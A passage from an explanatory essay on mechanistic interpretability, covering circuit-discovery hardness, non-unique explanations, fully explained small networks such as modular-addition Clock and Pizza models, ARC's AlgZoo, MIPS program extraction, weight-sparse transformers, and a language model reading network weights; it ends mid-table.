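The last row of the table describes the kind of circuit researchers can realistically find. They can delete neurons one at a time until the output changes, then put the last one back. The resulting circuit is sufficient and needs that neuron, but many of its other neurons may be unnecessary. Adolfi and colleagues note that a widely used method for automatic circuit discovery works in a similar way. They think this explains why it finds interesting circuits that are often not minimal or fully faithful.

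All the hardness results concern the worst case. Researchers prove them by turning problems already known to be hard into questions about specially constructed networks, and training may never produce networks like those. Checking whether two chip designs always give the same output is also hard in the worst case, yet chip makers do it routinely because real designs have structure that their software can exploit. Adolfi and colleagues suggest using such software on the NP-complete tasks, which can be translated into the logic problems it solves. A circuit also only needs to be small enough for a reader to understand, even if it isn't the smallest possible.

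Adolfi and colleagues accept that trained networks might have structure that makes circuits easier to find, but say the evidence so far is against it, because existing methods often give conflicting results or find unfaithful circuits. This is only indirect evidence, since a poor method can fail on an easy problem. The theorems show that no efficient method can find minimal circuits in every network, so a successful one will have to exploit some property particular to trained networks.

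### Several explanations of one network

A search may also turn up several answers. The two-neuron network from the start computes h₁ − 2·h₂, which the first program expressed as a count of the inputs minus twice `both`. One can also group the terms as (h₁ − h₂) − h₂, which gives another program:

```
either = min(1, a + b)       # h1 - h2: at least one input is on
both   = max(0, a + b - 1)   # h2: both inputs are on
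return either - both
```

The two programs agree with the network on all four inputs and on everything between them. The first describes the network as counting its inputs, and the second describes it as only checking whether any are on. Ablating the neurons one at a time will not show which description is correct, because `either` is a combination of two neurons. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) makes the general point that one can always choose new combinations of activations as variables, adjust the functions to match, and obtain another faithful model.

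In 2025, Méloux and colleagues studied the problem systematically in small networks trained on toy tasks, where a computer can list and check every candidate explanation. Researchers can find a circuit, a part of the network that produces the behaviour, and then ask what it computes, or they can start from an algorithm and look for a place in the network that matches it. Neither approach gave a unique answer. As Yavuz recounts, several circuits reproduced the same behaviour, and a single circuit had several interpretations. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues add in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) that different ways of matching algorithms to the network also passed the field's current tests.

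*From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (2026) proposes description length as a measurable standard for choosing among explanations, but two explanations can be equally short. In an example from *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), neurons A and B each copy the input, and the output is on if either neuron is. Either neuron alone gives the right output, so there are two smallest circuits, and neither describes the whole network. A researcher can discover this by switching B on while the input is off. The output turns on, although the circuit containing only A predicts that it will stay off.

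Yavuz found similar redundancy in language models. For some questions, changing all 12 neurons reversed the model's preference. Two non-overlapping subsets of those neurons could each reverse it alone in 3 of 10 such cases for Qwen3-1.7B, 7 of 10 for Llama-3.2-1B and 7 of 8 for Gemma-3-1B. This was more common when the model only weakly preferred the right answer, though Yavuz chose the cutoff for a weak preference after seeing some of the results.

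*All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) proves that such alternatives exist under certain conditions, essentially because a network's connections have so many subsets. Forty connections have about a trillion subsets. If the combined effect of a subset can take only a million distinguishable values, about a million subsets share each value on average, and many of them will have little in common.

Many different sets of neurons may each be enough to determine a network's answer. This matters more for a claim to have found "the" circuit than for a complete description, because a program that records every neuron's contribution does not have to choose among those sets.

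Circuits that look different may also compute the same thing. Bayat Makou and colleagues extracted 75 circuits for copying a token from earlier in a sequence, using five open language models from the Pythia family. They varied how common the tokens were and repeated each extraction three times. The circuits contained different connections, but connections found with rare tokens also helped with common ones, and vice versa. In all but the smallest model, a shared core of connections achieved at least 99% of the circuits' performance. To check that their tests could detect a real difference, they trained small transformers to follow two separate rules, and the tests distinguished the rules.

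However, they barely changed the method of analysis. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied seven choices an analyst has to make and found that the resulting circuits were not functionally interchangeable. Researchers therefore cannot assume that two circuits for the same behaviour are versions of one mechanism. They have to test each circuit under the conditions used to find the other.

Many source files compile to the same binary, and an ordinary decompiler can return any readable one. Two programs describing a language model would be equally good if they agreed on its outputs and on the effects of any change to its internals. The danger is in treating two labels as equivalent when they have only matched on the examples seen so far. For instance, "the user is a child" and "the text uses short words" may match on every example until an adult writes in short words.

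### Systems that one can predict only by running them

Astronomers can calculate the Earth's position far in the future without simulating every day in between. Stephen Wolfram, a physicist and computer scientist, argues that many processes are computationally irreducible, meaning that the only way to learn their outcome is to go through every step. According to *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones*, Wolfram also holds that forcing machine learning to be understandable would deprive it of the power of such processes.

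But one can understand a program without being able to predict its result:

```
for i in range(1000000):
    x = sha256(x)
```

SHA-256 is a function that scrambles data in a fixed series of public steps. A programmer can understand its code completely but, as far as anyone knows, must run it to find its output. A complete description of a neural network is also a program, so its users could run it whenever they needed a prediction. But if the network's behavior were irreducible in the same way, they still couldn't get general guarantees, such as that the model will never help with a certain kind of attack, whatever the input.

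How much this matters depends on how long the model runs. GPT-3 passes each token through 96 attention layers and 96 MLP layers and then stops. A model that writes thousands of tokens, each depending on the earlier ones, goes through a far longer process, and the behavior of a model that acts in the world also depends on how the world responds. Ayonrinde and Jaburi similarly argue that mechanistic interpretability explains models rather than the whole systems that act, and that a group of AI agents may behave in ways that an explanation of each agent does not capture.

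Rough predictions may be possible even then. Ecologists cannot predict which tree will fill a particular gap in a forest, but they can estimate the overall mix of species. For safety, such estimates help when the danger comes from a model's general tendencies, but much less when it comes from one rare action.

### Explanatory optimism

None of these arguments settles whether people could understand the extracted parts of a program. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) describes the belief that networks have a human-understandable description as the guiding idea of mechanistic interpretability, and notes that the field has no shared formal definition of such a description. Ayonrinde and Jaburi turn the belief into a conjecture called explanatory optimism. Its strong form is that people can understand everything important for the behaviour of an intelligence that contains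 explanatory knowledge, within some undefined class of complexity. The weak form makes the same claim about most important behaviour. Ayonrinde and Jaburi offer no argument for either form and invite others to define the terms and look for a proof.

The conjecture is, in effect, that networks do not depend heavily on alien concepts, which are concepts that shape a model's computation but that nobody could translate into human terms. Unfamiliar concepts are not alien if people could learn them. The strong form allows people enough time, good explanations, external memory and other tools.

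A single important alien concept would refute the strong form. Refuting the weak form would require showing that alien concepts account for so much of the important behaviour that people could not understand most of it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi suggest measuring "most" by the variance explained. Experiments could cast doubt on the weak form, for example by showing that most of a model's performance depends on features whose activity people cannot learn to predict even after long training. But people might fail only because nobody has found the right explanation yet. Disproving the weak form would require a precise account of what people can understand, and no such account exists. Ayonrinde and Jaburi think a convincing case against the weak form should lead researchers to reconsider their direction.

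The counting argument does not refute explanatory optimism, because a random function contains no explanatory knowledge. The conjecture would also hold for a model whose program was a billion lines long, as long as every line made sense to a patient reader, even though one person would need centuries to read it all.

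## Small trained networks explained in full

Explanatory optimism is easiest to test on networks small enough for a researcher to examine every part. The researcher picks a simple task, trains a network until it rarely makes a mistake, and tries to work out from the weights how it gets its answers. Researchers have explained some of these networks but have failed to explain others that have only a few hundred parameters.

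### Addition on a circle

*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) is perhaps the best-known success. The researchers trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers from 0 to 112 and give the remainder after dividing by 113, so that 100 + 50 gives 37. This is modular addition, the same kind of arithmetic that tells us a three-hour meeting starting at 10 ends at 1. The network had four attention heads, 512 neurons and about 227,000 parameters, and it trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs.

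At first the network memorised its training pairs and did badly on the rest. Only after about 10,000 passes through the data did it start to answer nearly all the unseen pairs correctly, a delayed jump that researchers call grokking. By then it was adding angles:

1. The embedding table turns each number into a position on a circle, stored as a cosine and a sine. For a modulus of P, the number a sits at the angle wa, where w is 360°/P or a whole multiple of it.
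2. The attention heads and the MLP layer combine the two positions into the position of the sum, using two identities from school trigonometry: cos(wa + wb) = cos(wa)·cos(wb) − sin(wa)·sin(wb), and sin(wa + wb) = sin(wa)·cos(wb) + cos(wa)·sin(wb).
3. For each possible answer c, the output weights compute cos(wa + wb − wc), which equals cos(wa + wb)·cos(wc) + sin(wa + wb)·sin(wc). This score reaches its maximum of 1 only when c is the right answer.

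The network never has to divide. A sum that is too large simply goes past 360° and comes round again.

With a modulus of 5, one can do the whole calculation by hand. Each step is 72°, so 3 sits at 216° and 4 at 288°:

| Number | Angle | Cosine | Sine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 216° | −0.81 | −0.59 |
| 4 | 288° | 0.31 | −0.95 |

The cosine of the summed angle is (−0.81 × 0.31) − (−0.59 × −0.95) = −0.25 − 0.56 = −0.81. The sine is (−0.59 × 0.31) + (−0.81 × −0.95) = −0.18 + 0.77 = 0.59. These are the cosine and sine of 144°, where the number 2 sits. The third step gives these scores:

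| Possible answer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | −0.81 | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.31 | −0.81 |

The highest score belongs to 2, which is the remainder when 7 is divided by 5.

With a modulus of 113, a single circle separates the answers poorly. If each step is 360°/113, or about 3.2°, an answer that is wrong by 1 scores 0.998, against 1 for the right answer. The network therefore uses five circles, with steps 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 times as large, and adds up the scores. On the first circle, an answer that is wrong by 8 still scores 0.998, because 8 × 14 is 112 and 113 makes a full turn. But it scores −0.99 on the second circle. If all five circles count equally, its total is 1.4, against 5 for the right answer.

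Written as a program, the explanation fits in a few lines:

```
score = [0] * 113
for k in (14, 35, 41, 42, 52):                   # the five circles
    w = 2 * pi * k / 113
    x = cos(w*a)*cos(w*b) - sin(w*a)*sin(w*b)    # cosine of the summed angle
    y = sin(w*a)*cos(w*b) + cos(w*a)*sin(w*b)    # sine of the summed angle
    for c in range(113):
        score[c] += strength[k] * (x*cos(w*c) + y*sin(w*c))
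return score.index(max(score))
```

The only numbers that come from the network are the five multiples and five strengths. A programmer would normally write `(a + b) % 113`, which gives the same answers by a different method.

Nanda and colleagues supported this account with several tests. The final weights, which turn the neurons' activations into scores, consist almost entirely of ten patterns, a cosine and a sine for each of the five circles, and the remainder is less than 0.55% of the weights' overall size. Of the 512 neurons, 433 follow a simple formula in the sines and cosines of a single circle, which accounts for at least 85% of each neuron's variation. Replacing these neurons with their formulas raised the loss by only 3%. Removing any one of the five circles' frequencies from the output made the predictions much worse, while removing everything else reduced the loss by 70%. When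 the researchers deleted the ten patterns from the neurons' activations, the loss rose to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 from giving all 113 answers equal probability.

Scores computed with the formula in the program above matched 95% of the variation in the network's own scores and had a lower loss than the network's. The program leaves out the other 5%, which made the network's predictions slightly worse. This omission hardly matters for a network that gets practically every answer right, but when the goal is to understand a model's rare mistakes, a program that performs better than the model would have left out what causes them.

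Nanda and colleagues also used the explanation to track how the circuit formed during training. They measured how well earlier versions of the network did with only the five frequencies, and how badly they did without them. The network had been building the circuit gradually since about pass 1,400, while its accuracy on unseen pairs stayed low. The sudden improvement came after pass 9,400, when training removed the memorised answers that were getting in the way.

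Modular addition may be an unusually easy case. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) extends the approach to other modular operations and warns that exact analysis would be difficult, because some of them have no known formula to look for. It instead proposes measuring how much the weights concentrate on a few frequencies or favour sines over cosines.

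### Clock and Pizza

An explanation of one network may not apply to another trained on the same task, even when the task is modular addition. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained networks to add modulo 59. An ordinary one-layer transformer learned the method described above, which they named the Clock. When they changed the attention heads so that every position always got the same weight, the network learned a different algorithm, which they named the Pizza.

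The Clock multiplies a number that depends on a by one that depends on b. Attention makes this possible because a head multiplies the information it copies by a weight that depends on the input. Without input-dependent weights, the network has only sums and ReLUs. The Pizza starts from the same circle but averages the two positions, which gives their midpoint.

With the modulus of 5, three pairs have the answer 2:

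| Pair | Angles | Direction of the midpoint | Distance from the centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 + 1 | 72° and 72° | 72° | 1.00 |
| 0 + 2 | 0° and 144° | 72° | 0.31 |
| 3 + 4 | 216° and 288° | 252° | 0.81 |

Since 72° and 252° are opposite directions, all three midpoints lie on one line through the centre. The midpoints of pairs with other answers lie on other lines, which cut the circle like a pizza. The network only needs to find which line the midpoint is on. It can do this with absolute values, which are easy to build from ReLUs because |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x).

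This method works poorly for pairs of numbers on opposite sides of the circle. On a 12-hour clock, 1 and 7 average to the centre, and so do 2 and 8, even though the first pair sums to 8 and the second to 10. The network therefore uses several circles with different step sizes, so that numbers opposite each other on one circle are closer on another. When Zhong and colleagues left the network only one circle, its accuracy fell to 32.8%. It was 91.4% with three circles and 100% with six.

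Both networks arrange the numbers in circles and answer every question correctly, but their scores distinguish them. Unlike the Clock's, the Pizza's score for the right answer depends on the difference between a and b, because it is lower when the midpoint is near the centre. When the researchers reduced the constant-attention network to a single circle, the Pizza formula accounted for 99% of the variation in its scores and the Clock formula for 75%. Someone who had tested only the Clock formula might have taken the 75% as evidence that it was mostly correct.

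Zhong and colleagues then varied the strength of attention between the two extremes. Networks with stronger attention tended to learn the Clock, though wider networks switched from the Pizza to the Clock only at higher attention strengths. Some networks may combine the two. Only 34% of the one-layer networks met the researchers' criterion for circular embeddings, and the share was between 6% and 12% for networks with two to four layers. Others arranged the numbers along lines or in more complicated curves, and Zhong and colleagues left the algorithms these networks use for future work. Most of the networks in the experiment therefore had no detailed explanation, even though the task has been studied heavily.

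*Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy Across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks* (Huang and Rajan, 2026) compared thousands of networks trained on memory and decision-making tasks, and also found very different internal solutions among networks that performed equally well. Decompiling a network therefore requires reading that network's own weights. Past explanations can still save work. Once Zhong and colleagues knew what to measure, they could automatically sort new networks into Clocks and Pizzas.

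### Scoring an explanation by the proof it allows

A false explanation can match most of a network's output, so a stricter test would be useful. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) applied the idea that a better explanation of a network allows a shorter proof of its accuracy. They scored each proof on its length, counted in the arithmetic operations needed to check it, and on how close its guaranteed accuracy was to the network's actual accuracy.

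Researchers trained 151 small transformers, from different random starting points, to read four numbers between 0 and 63 and return the largest. Each network has one attention head and no MLP layer, and their average accuracy was 99.92%. The head attends more to larger numbers and copies what it attends to. Each increase of 1 in a number multiplies the attention it receives by about 3.4. If the inputs are 5, 20, 22 and 23, then 23 gets about 76% of the attention, 22 gets 22%, 20 gets 2% and 5 gets practically none, so the network returns 23.

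The longest proof runs the network on all 16.8 million possible inputs. A shorter proof uses the fact that attention takes a weighted average. If the network is right on certain simple sequences containing only the largest number, the last number and at most one other, it must also be right on sequences that mix them. Still shorter proofs treat many of the smaller numbers alike, because the attention head gives them little weight. The table shows four of the 102 kinds of proof the researchers tried, with average guarantees across the 151 networks. The last column gives how many numbers one would still have to measure to determine the network's behaviour after accepting the explanation.

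| How the proof works | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy | Numbers left unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs every input | 140 trillion | 99.9% | 1.1 billion |
| Checks only the simple sequences | 34 million | 95.3% | 16,000 |
| Also groups the smaller numbers together | 2 million | 70.2% | 8,000 |
| Also uses a cheaper limit on errors in the attention scores | 2 million | 31.6% | 4,000 |

Using a little understanding of the networks made the proof about four million times shorter and lowered the guaranteed accuracy by less than five percentage points. Shortening the proof further lowered the guarantee much more, although the networks' actual accuracy hadn't changed.

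The problem was the part of each network that the explanation left out. Ablating a part shows what happens on typical inputs, but a proof has to hold even if the unexplained parts cause as much error as possible. The previous section described a neuron with 10,000 weak connections, each contributing 0.01 or −0.01. Their sum is typically about 1, but someone who doesn't know the signs can only prove that it is at most 100.

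In the network that Gross and colleagues studied, a single pattern, "larger numbers get more attention", dominates the attention scores and is about 620 times as strong as the next one. The scores come from multiplying several matrices together, and simplifying each matrix separately leaves a small error in each. The researchers could not prove that these errors stay small when multiplied, except by doing the full multiplication they were trying to avoid. Without it, the limit they could prove on the error was orders of magnitude too high to guarantee anything useful. They speculate that many networks may have no short explanation of why such errors don't build up.

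The attempt also exposed a gap in the explanation. "The head copies the number" leaves out how the network copies 64 different numbers through only 32 dimensions. The researchers could not find a way to prove with little computation that this copying works, which they think is partly because they do not understand how it works. Their proofs also gave no substantially new insight into the networks. The approach still seems sound as a way of scoring explanations. In several kinds of proof, the guarantee was tighter for networks whose attention scores followed the single pattern more closely, even when the proofs were equally long.

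### AlgZoo

Gross and colleagues suggest settling for estimates that hold in typical cases, as does the Alignment Research Center (ARC), the research organisation that funded their project. ARC's *AlgZoo*, published in January 2026, is a collection of trained networks with between 8 and 1,408 parameters. It has four families, one for each task. Some are transformers, and others are recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time and update a small set of hidden neurons after each. According to *candle-mi 0.1.8*, a software library that supports the collection, the networks output either a choice among positions in the sequence or a single number.

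ARC has spent the most time on recurrent networks that find the position of the second-largest number in a sequence:

| Parameters | Hidden neurons | Length of sequence | Accuracy | Explained? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 2 | 99.99% | Yes |
| 32 | 4 | 3 | 98.5% | More or less |
| 432 | 16 | 10 | 95.3% | In part |

For ARC, explaining a network means estimating how well it performs by reasoning from its weights, without running it on examples. By the easier of ARC's two standards, a good estimate should be at least as accurate as sampling (running the network on random inputs and counting the mistakes) for the same amount of computation.

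The harder standard, surprise accounting, measures the coincidences an explanation leaves unexplained in bits, where one bit is as surprising as correctly calling a coin toss. If only one in a million candidate networks would perform as well as the trained one, training has done about 20 bits of selection, because 2²⁰ is about a million. An explanation counts as full understanding if its own surprising steps plus any remaining surprise total no more than the amount of selection training did.

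The ten-parameter network meets this standard. In a sequence of two numbers, the second-largest is just the smaller one, and the network finds it by subtraction. ARC's researchers built a perfect version by hand, with every weight equal to 1 or −1. If the inputs are x₀ and x₁, its two hidden neurons end up as ReLU(x₁ − x₀) and ReLU(x₀ − x₁). For 3 and 5 these are 2 and 0, and the output weights turn them into a score of 2 for the first position and −2 for the second. The network therefore picks the 3. As code, this is:

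```
difference = x1 - x0
return 0 if difference > 0 else 1    # position of the smaller number
```

For some inputs, the trained network should weight the two numbers equally but is off by about one part in 2,000. From this the researchers calculated that it should make about one mistake in 13,000, very close to the rate they measured. Finding the rate by sampling would have taken tens of thousands of runs. The surprising steps in the explanation total about 40 bits, which plausibly matches how much selection training had to do.

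The researchers explained this network by checking every region of inputs in which it behaves linearly. The number of regions grows exponentially with sequence length, so this approach soon becomes impractical. For the 32-parameter network, they reduced the work by using approximate symmetries in the weights. Their estimate roughly matched the result from sampling, but they are less sure that they fully understand this network.

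The 432-parameter network has too many regions for this, so they looked for meaningful neurons instead, and found some. Two neurons keep track of the largest number so far:

```
old_max = old_max + excess         # neuron 2
excess  = max(0, x - old_max)      # neuron 4, where x is the newest number
```

Neurons 2 and 4 both start at 0. For the sequence 3, 9, 7, neuron 2 takes the values 0, 3 and 9, and neuron 4 takes the values 3, 6 and 0. Their sum is always the largest number so far, or 0 if every number has been negative. A third neuron computes how far the newest number falls short of this maximum. Two more compute how far it falls short of the maximum when one earlier item is left out. Leaving items out is useful because the maximum drops only when the largest number is left out, and it then drops to the second-largest.

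That roughly explains 5 of the 16 hidden neurons. Most of the other 11 have many strong connections and are harder to separate. ARC's researchers extended the idea into a hand-built network that is 99% accurate, but it needs 22 hidden neurons. They could not match most of the trained network's neurons to those in their version, so they still didn't know how the trained network does the task. They also had no way to track the errors in their approximations. They describe matching sampling on this network as a formidable research challenge, and say that doing so for most of AlgZoo's larger networks would be a major breakthrough.

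ARC invited others to try, and volunteers soon described more of the 432-parameter network. One found a formula that reproduces the activity of four neurons almost exactly from the largest and second-largest numbers so far and how long ago the largest appeared. But the volunteer found it largely by observing the neurons, and had only partly worked out how the weights produce it. The formula also did not yield the accuracy estimate that ARC had asked for. No person or AI system appears to have published a full solution since.

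ARC itself has made more progress on untrained networks, whose weights are random. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that tracks the approximate statistical distribution of activations from layer to layer, starting with averages and correlations, rather than running sample inputs through the network. For networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, it was in some cases over 100 times as accurate as sampling for the same amount of computation. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* describes the result as an early step. In 2026 ARC also launched a contest to improve the method, with at least $100,000 in prizes. An entrant writing as jamesrahenry reported in August that sampling was still the best approach in the contest's first phase.

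Random networks have no learned algorithm, so these estimates don't solve AlgZoo. Even a solution might not produce a readable program, because ARC is looking for an automatic procedure that works out a network's performance from its weights. The procedure would output a single number, which a person could read without learning what any neuron does. ARC says that "interpretability" may be the wrong word for this.

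### Automatic extraction into Python

People did most of this work by hand. Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Opening the AI black box*, automated the whole process for simple recurrent networks. Their program, MIPS (short for mechanistic-interpretability-based program synthesis), trains a network on a task and then turns it into Python code:

1. It looks for the smallest network that gets every test example right.
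2. It simplifies the weights by converting them into an equivalent form with as many zeros and whole numbers as possible.
3. It records the hidden neurons' activations on many inputs and checks whether they fall into tight clusters. If they do, it gives each cluster a label made of whole numbers or of bits (zeros and ones).
4. It writes out tables showing how each label and input lead to the next label and to the output.
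5. It searches for the shortest formula that reproduces each table, and puts the formulas into a Python loop.

For example, if a neuron's activation only takes the values 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7, the gaps between them are all multiples of 1.5, so MIPS can rewrite the values as 1, 2, 4 and 5, with a rule for converting them back.

From a network that adds binary numbers, it recovered the method that children learn for decimals, adding one column at a time and carrying. The core of the program is two lines, where `c` and `d` are the digits in the current column:

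```
next_a = b ^ c ^ d      # 1 if one or all three of them are 1
next_b = b+c+d > 1
```

MIPS did not supply the comment, and a reader has to work out that `b` is the carried digit. One advantage of the code over the network is that Michaud and colleagues could use verification software to prove that the code adds any two binary numbers correctly, including ones longer than any they had tested.

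The second step, simplification, can determine whether the resulting program is readable. One network returned the sum of the last five numbers it had read. Without the simplification, MIPS produced an unreadable Python program whose five variables started at values such as 198 and 483 and affected one another at every step. With it, the Python program stored the last five numbers and added them up.

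Michaud and colleagues tried MIPS on 62 tasks and solved 32, counting a task as solved only if the program was always right. They had already discarded any task that their networks could not learn perfectly, so each of the 30 failures was a failure to extract the algorithm. GPT-4 Turbo, then OpenAI's newest model, solved 30 of the tasks by guessing the rule from examples, without seeing a network. MIPS solved 13 that GPT-4 Turbo did not. The failures are often close relatives of the successes:

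| Kind of task | Solved | Not solved |
|---|---|---|
| Add two numbers digit by digit | Base 2 | Bases 3 to 7 |
| Keep a running total modulo some number | 3 | 4 to 8 |
| Tell whether the last few bits contain an odd number of ones | Last 2 or 3 bits | Last 4 bits |
| Add up the last few numbers | Last 2 to 7 | None |
| Find the largest or smallest number so far | Neither | Both |
| Find the most common number so far | None | All three versions |
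| Simulate a moving object | Free motion, gravity, a spring | A magnetic field |

The researchers give two main reasons for the failures. In some networks the clusters were blurred, so a few entries in the table were wrong, and no short formula fits a table with errors. A person could often still see the intended rule in the table. Other networks, including those that find the most common number, had no clusters because they stored information in continuous quantities. MIPS assumes that a network moves among a limited number of separate states, so it had no states to label in these networks.

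The computation MIPS needs also grows quickly. When the clusters stand for bits, MIPS tries every way of assigning labels to them, which means 24 ways for two bits, 40,320 for three and about 21 trillion for four. The researchers suggest extending MIPS to transformers and other kinds of data, though the search for labels would presumably need a more efficient method.

### From small networks to large ones

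These experiments show that some trained networks have a readable description. A page of trigonometry reproduces nearly everything the modular addition network does, even though nobody designed the network to be readable. But the researchers knew in advance what correct answers looked like, and the algorithms they found used familiar mathematics. Most of what a language model does has no known formula for researchers to recognise in the weights.

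Parameter count is a poor guide to how hard a network is to explain. Nanda and colleagues explained a network with 227,000 parameters three years before ARC reported failing with one that has 432. One reason is that the larger network performs modular addition, which is so regular that a few patterns repeat throughout the weights. The teams also used different standards. Nanda and colleagues checked that their formulas preserved the network's predictions, while ARC wants to calculate a network's accuracy from its weights. ARC knows of the work on modular addition but still thinks the field is far from fully understanding AlgZoo's networks by ARC's standard.

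ARC argues that language models can easily do AlgZoo's tasks, so fully understanding these networks is practically a prerequisite for fully understanding a language model. The argument is convincing under ARC's definition of "fully". It is weaker if the goal is an approximate program with a stated error, because a function labelled "find the second-largest number" could be useful even if it were wrong in some cases. Tiny networks may also be unusually hard to read for their size. ARC's readable version of the 432-parameter network needed 22 hidden neurons, while the trained network has 16 and is less accurate. A larger network might have enough neurons to represent its variables separately, although superposition suggests that large models use all the capacity they have.

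Small networks also avoid two problems found in large models. First, most of the networks described here have a single layer, so errors in an explanation have much less chance to build up than in a large language model. Second, each network performs only one task. Nanda and colleagues note that theirs uses a single circuit and that analysing it took a great deal of manual effort. In a large model, many circuits pass information through the same residual stream, and researchers have to separate them before they can start the kind of analysis that worked for modular addition.

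## Networks designed to be readable, and AI models that translate weights into code

Ordinary training does nothing to make a network readable, which is partly why a team of researchers can spend months trying to understand a few hundred parameters. Some researchers have built networks that are easier to read. Others have used a language model to analyze ordinary networks, since it can work through far more numbers than a person would.

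### Compiled and sparse transformers

One way to get a readable transformer is to compile it from a program instead of training it. In 2023, Lindner and colleagues released Tracr, a compiler that turns a program into transformer weights that run it. The programs are written in RASP, a small language for describing what transformers compute. According to *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (Goworek, Hickey and colleagues, 2026), Lindner's team wanted test cases for interpretability methods. Researchers can try a method on a Tracr network and compare the result with the source program. But a compiled transformer contains only what its programmer put in, so Tracr can't show whether training would produce something similar.

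In November 2025, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, described a compromise that they had developed at OpenAI. They trained transformers on data as usual, but forced nearly all the weights to be zero:

1. They began with a transformer much like GPT-2, an OpenAI language model from 2019, and trained it to predict the next token in Python code.
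2. After every training step, they kept the largest weights in each matrix and reset the others to zero.
3. They gradually reduced the share of weights they kept. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was not zero.

A neuron in an ordinary transformer can read from and write to every channel of the residual stream (a channel is one of the numbers in the running sum), while a neuron in a sparse transformer can use only a few. Spreading one concept over many channels uses up scarce connections, so training tends to keep each concept in one place.

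Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks to test whether this made the models easier to read. Each task is a choice between two possible next tokens in a piece of code. For each task, they cut the model down to the smallest circuit that could still perform it. They gave every neuron, every attention channel and every point of contact with the residual stream an on-off switch, and an optimiser turned off as many switches as possible while holding the task loss at 0.15, equivalent to giving the right token a probability of about 86%. They fixed each switched-off part at its average activation over the whole training text, which is the stricter form of mean ablation.

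The researchers compared a sparse model with a dense one (an ordinary model without the forced zeros) that predicted Python equally well. At any given task loss, the sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller. Ablating only the circuits severely damaged performance on the tasks, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

### A circuit that closes strings

In Python, a piece of quoted text can start with a single or a double quotation mark but must end with the same kind. After `print("Circuit sparsity`, the right next token is `")`, and after `print('Circuit sparsity` it is `')`. One of the sparse models chooses between them in two steps:

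1. Two neurons in the first MLP layer write two signals into the residual stream at every token. One signal is positive for both `("` and `('`, and so marks where the quoted text began. The other is positive for `("` and negative for `('`.
2. In a later layer, an attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second signal from there to the current token. A positive value favours `")` and a negative one favours `')`.

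As a program, with simplified numbers, this is:

```
# Range: code that has opened exactly one string
for token in text:
    if token in ['("', "('"]:              # first signal
        kind = 1 if token == '("' else -1  # second signal
return '")' if kind > 0 else "')"
```

The circuit has 12 parts and 9 connections, few enough for Gao and colleagues to draw in one diagram. But its two neurons and two attention channels have 41 connections to the rest of the model. The program covers only the nine that matter for closing strings, and a complete description would also have to cover the other 32. The researchers also found that only some of the parts kept exactly the same meaning throughout the training text.

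A reader can use the explanation of another circuit to predict when the model will fail. A model that has opened a list inside another list has to close both, with `]]` instead of `]`. The sparse model detects each opening bracket, averages the detector's output over all the tokens so far, and treats a high average as a sign of nesting. With two opening brackets in 20 tokens, the average is 0.1. With two in 80 tokens, it is 0.025, which is lower than the 0.05 that a single bracket gives in 20 tokens. The model should therefore mistake a long nested list for a flat one. Gao and colleagues tested this prediction on the whole model, with nothing removed, and the model did fail on longer lists. Extra brackets in earlier lines, even inside a comment, could also make it print `]]` for a flat list.

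This is strong evidence that the circuit is faithful, since the researchers used it to predict a mistake they had not seen. However, they interpreted only three of the 20 tasks by hand, and chose those three because they looked simple. Each took a researcher about a day. The models have between about 0.9 million and 15 million nonzero weights, so at nine connections a day, even the smallest would take one person about 270 years. Much of that day went on checks that a computer might do faster, but the estimate gives some idea of how much more work it takes to explain a whole model than a single behaviour.

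Gao and colleagues also call sparse models extremely inefficient to train and run, and think they are unlikely ever to match the best language models. The training procedure calculates an adjustment for every weight, including the ones it is about to reset to zero. With the total number of weights fixed, setting more of them to zero made the circuits simpler but the predictions worse. Increasing the total while keeping the same number of nonzero weights improved both, but the team had not found a way to keep models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

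They also tried to explain an existing dense model by training a sparse one alongside a set of translators, called bridges, which convert the activations at each layer of one model into those of the other. The sparse model and bridges are trained to reproduce the dense model's output even when the computation starts in one model and finishes in the other. If this worked well enough, researchers could read the sparse model in place of the dense one. The results so far are preliminary, and any error in the bridges would carry over into the explanation.

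### Weight-space programming

Another approach is to leave the network unchanged and use a more capable AI model to read it. In November 2026, Takehi, Teoh and colleagues reported in *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming* that GPT-6 Astra, a language model OpenAI had released two months earlier, could read and write the weights of other networks. The four researchers, all at MIT, used the term "weight-space programming" for reasoning about weights instead of training them. They said Astra was far better at this than one would expect people or conventional algorithms to be.

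Astra had very different amounts of help in their eight experiments. Honnibal (2026), in *The 'Astra can read and write weights to improve Qwen' post*, sorted the experiments by what Astra was allowed to use. In the table, PPO stands for proximal policy optimisation, a standard method of training a network by trial and error.

| Task | Weights in the network | What Astra had besides the task | Result |
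|---|---|---|---|
| Name the game a network plays | 17,000 | The weights | 4 of 4 |
| Name the shape an image generator draws | 24,000 | The weights | 3 of 3 |
| Repair the controller of a simulated car | 172,000 | The weights and a record of one failure | Success rate rose from 0% to 100% |
| Write networks for three small video games | 20,000 | No tools | Beat networks that PPO trained for 100 million steps |
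| Write a network that plays Go on a small board | 1.5 million | Python and up to 50 runs | Beat networks that PPO trained |
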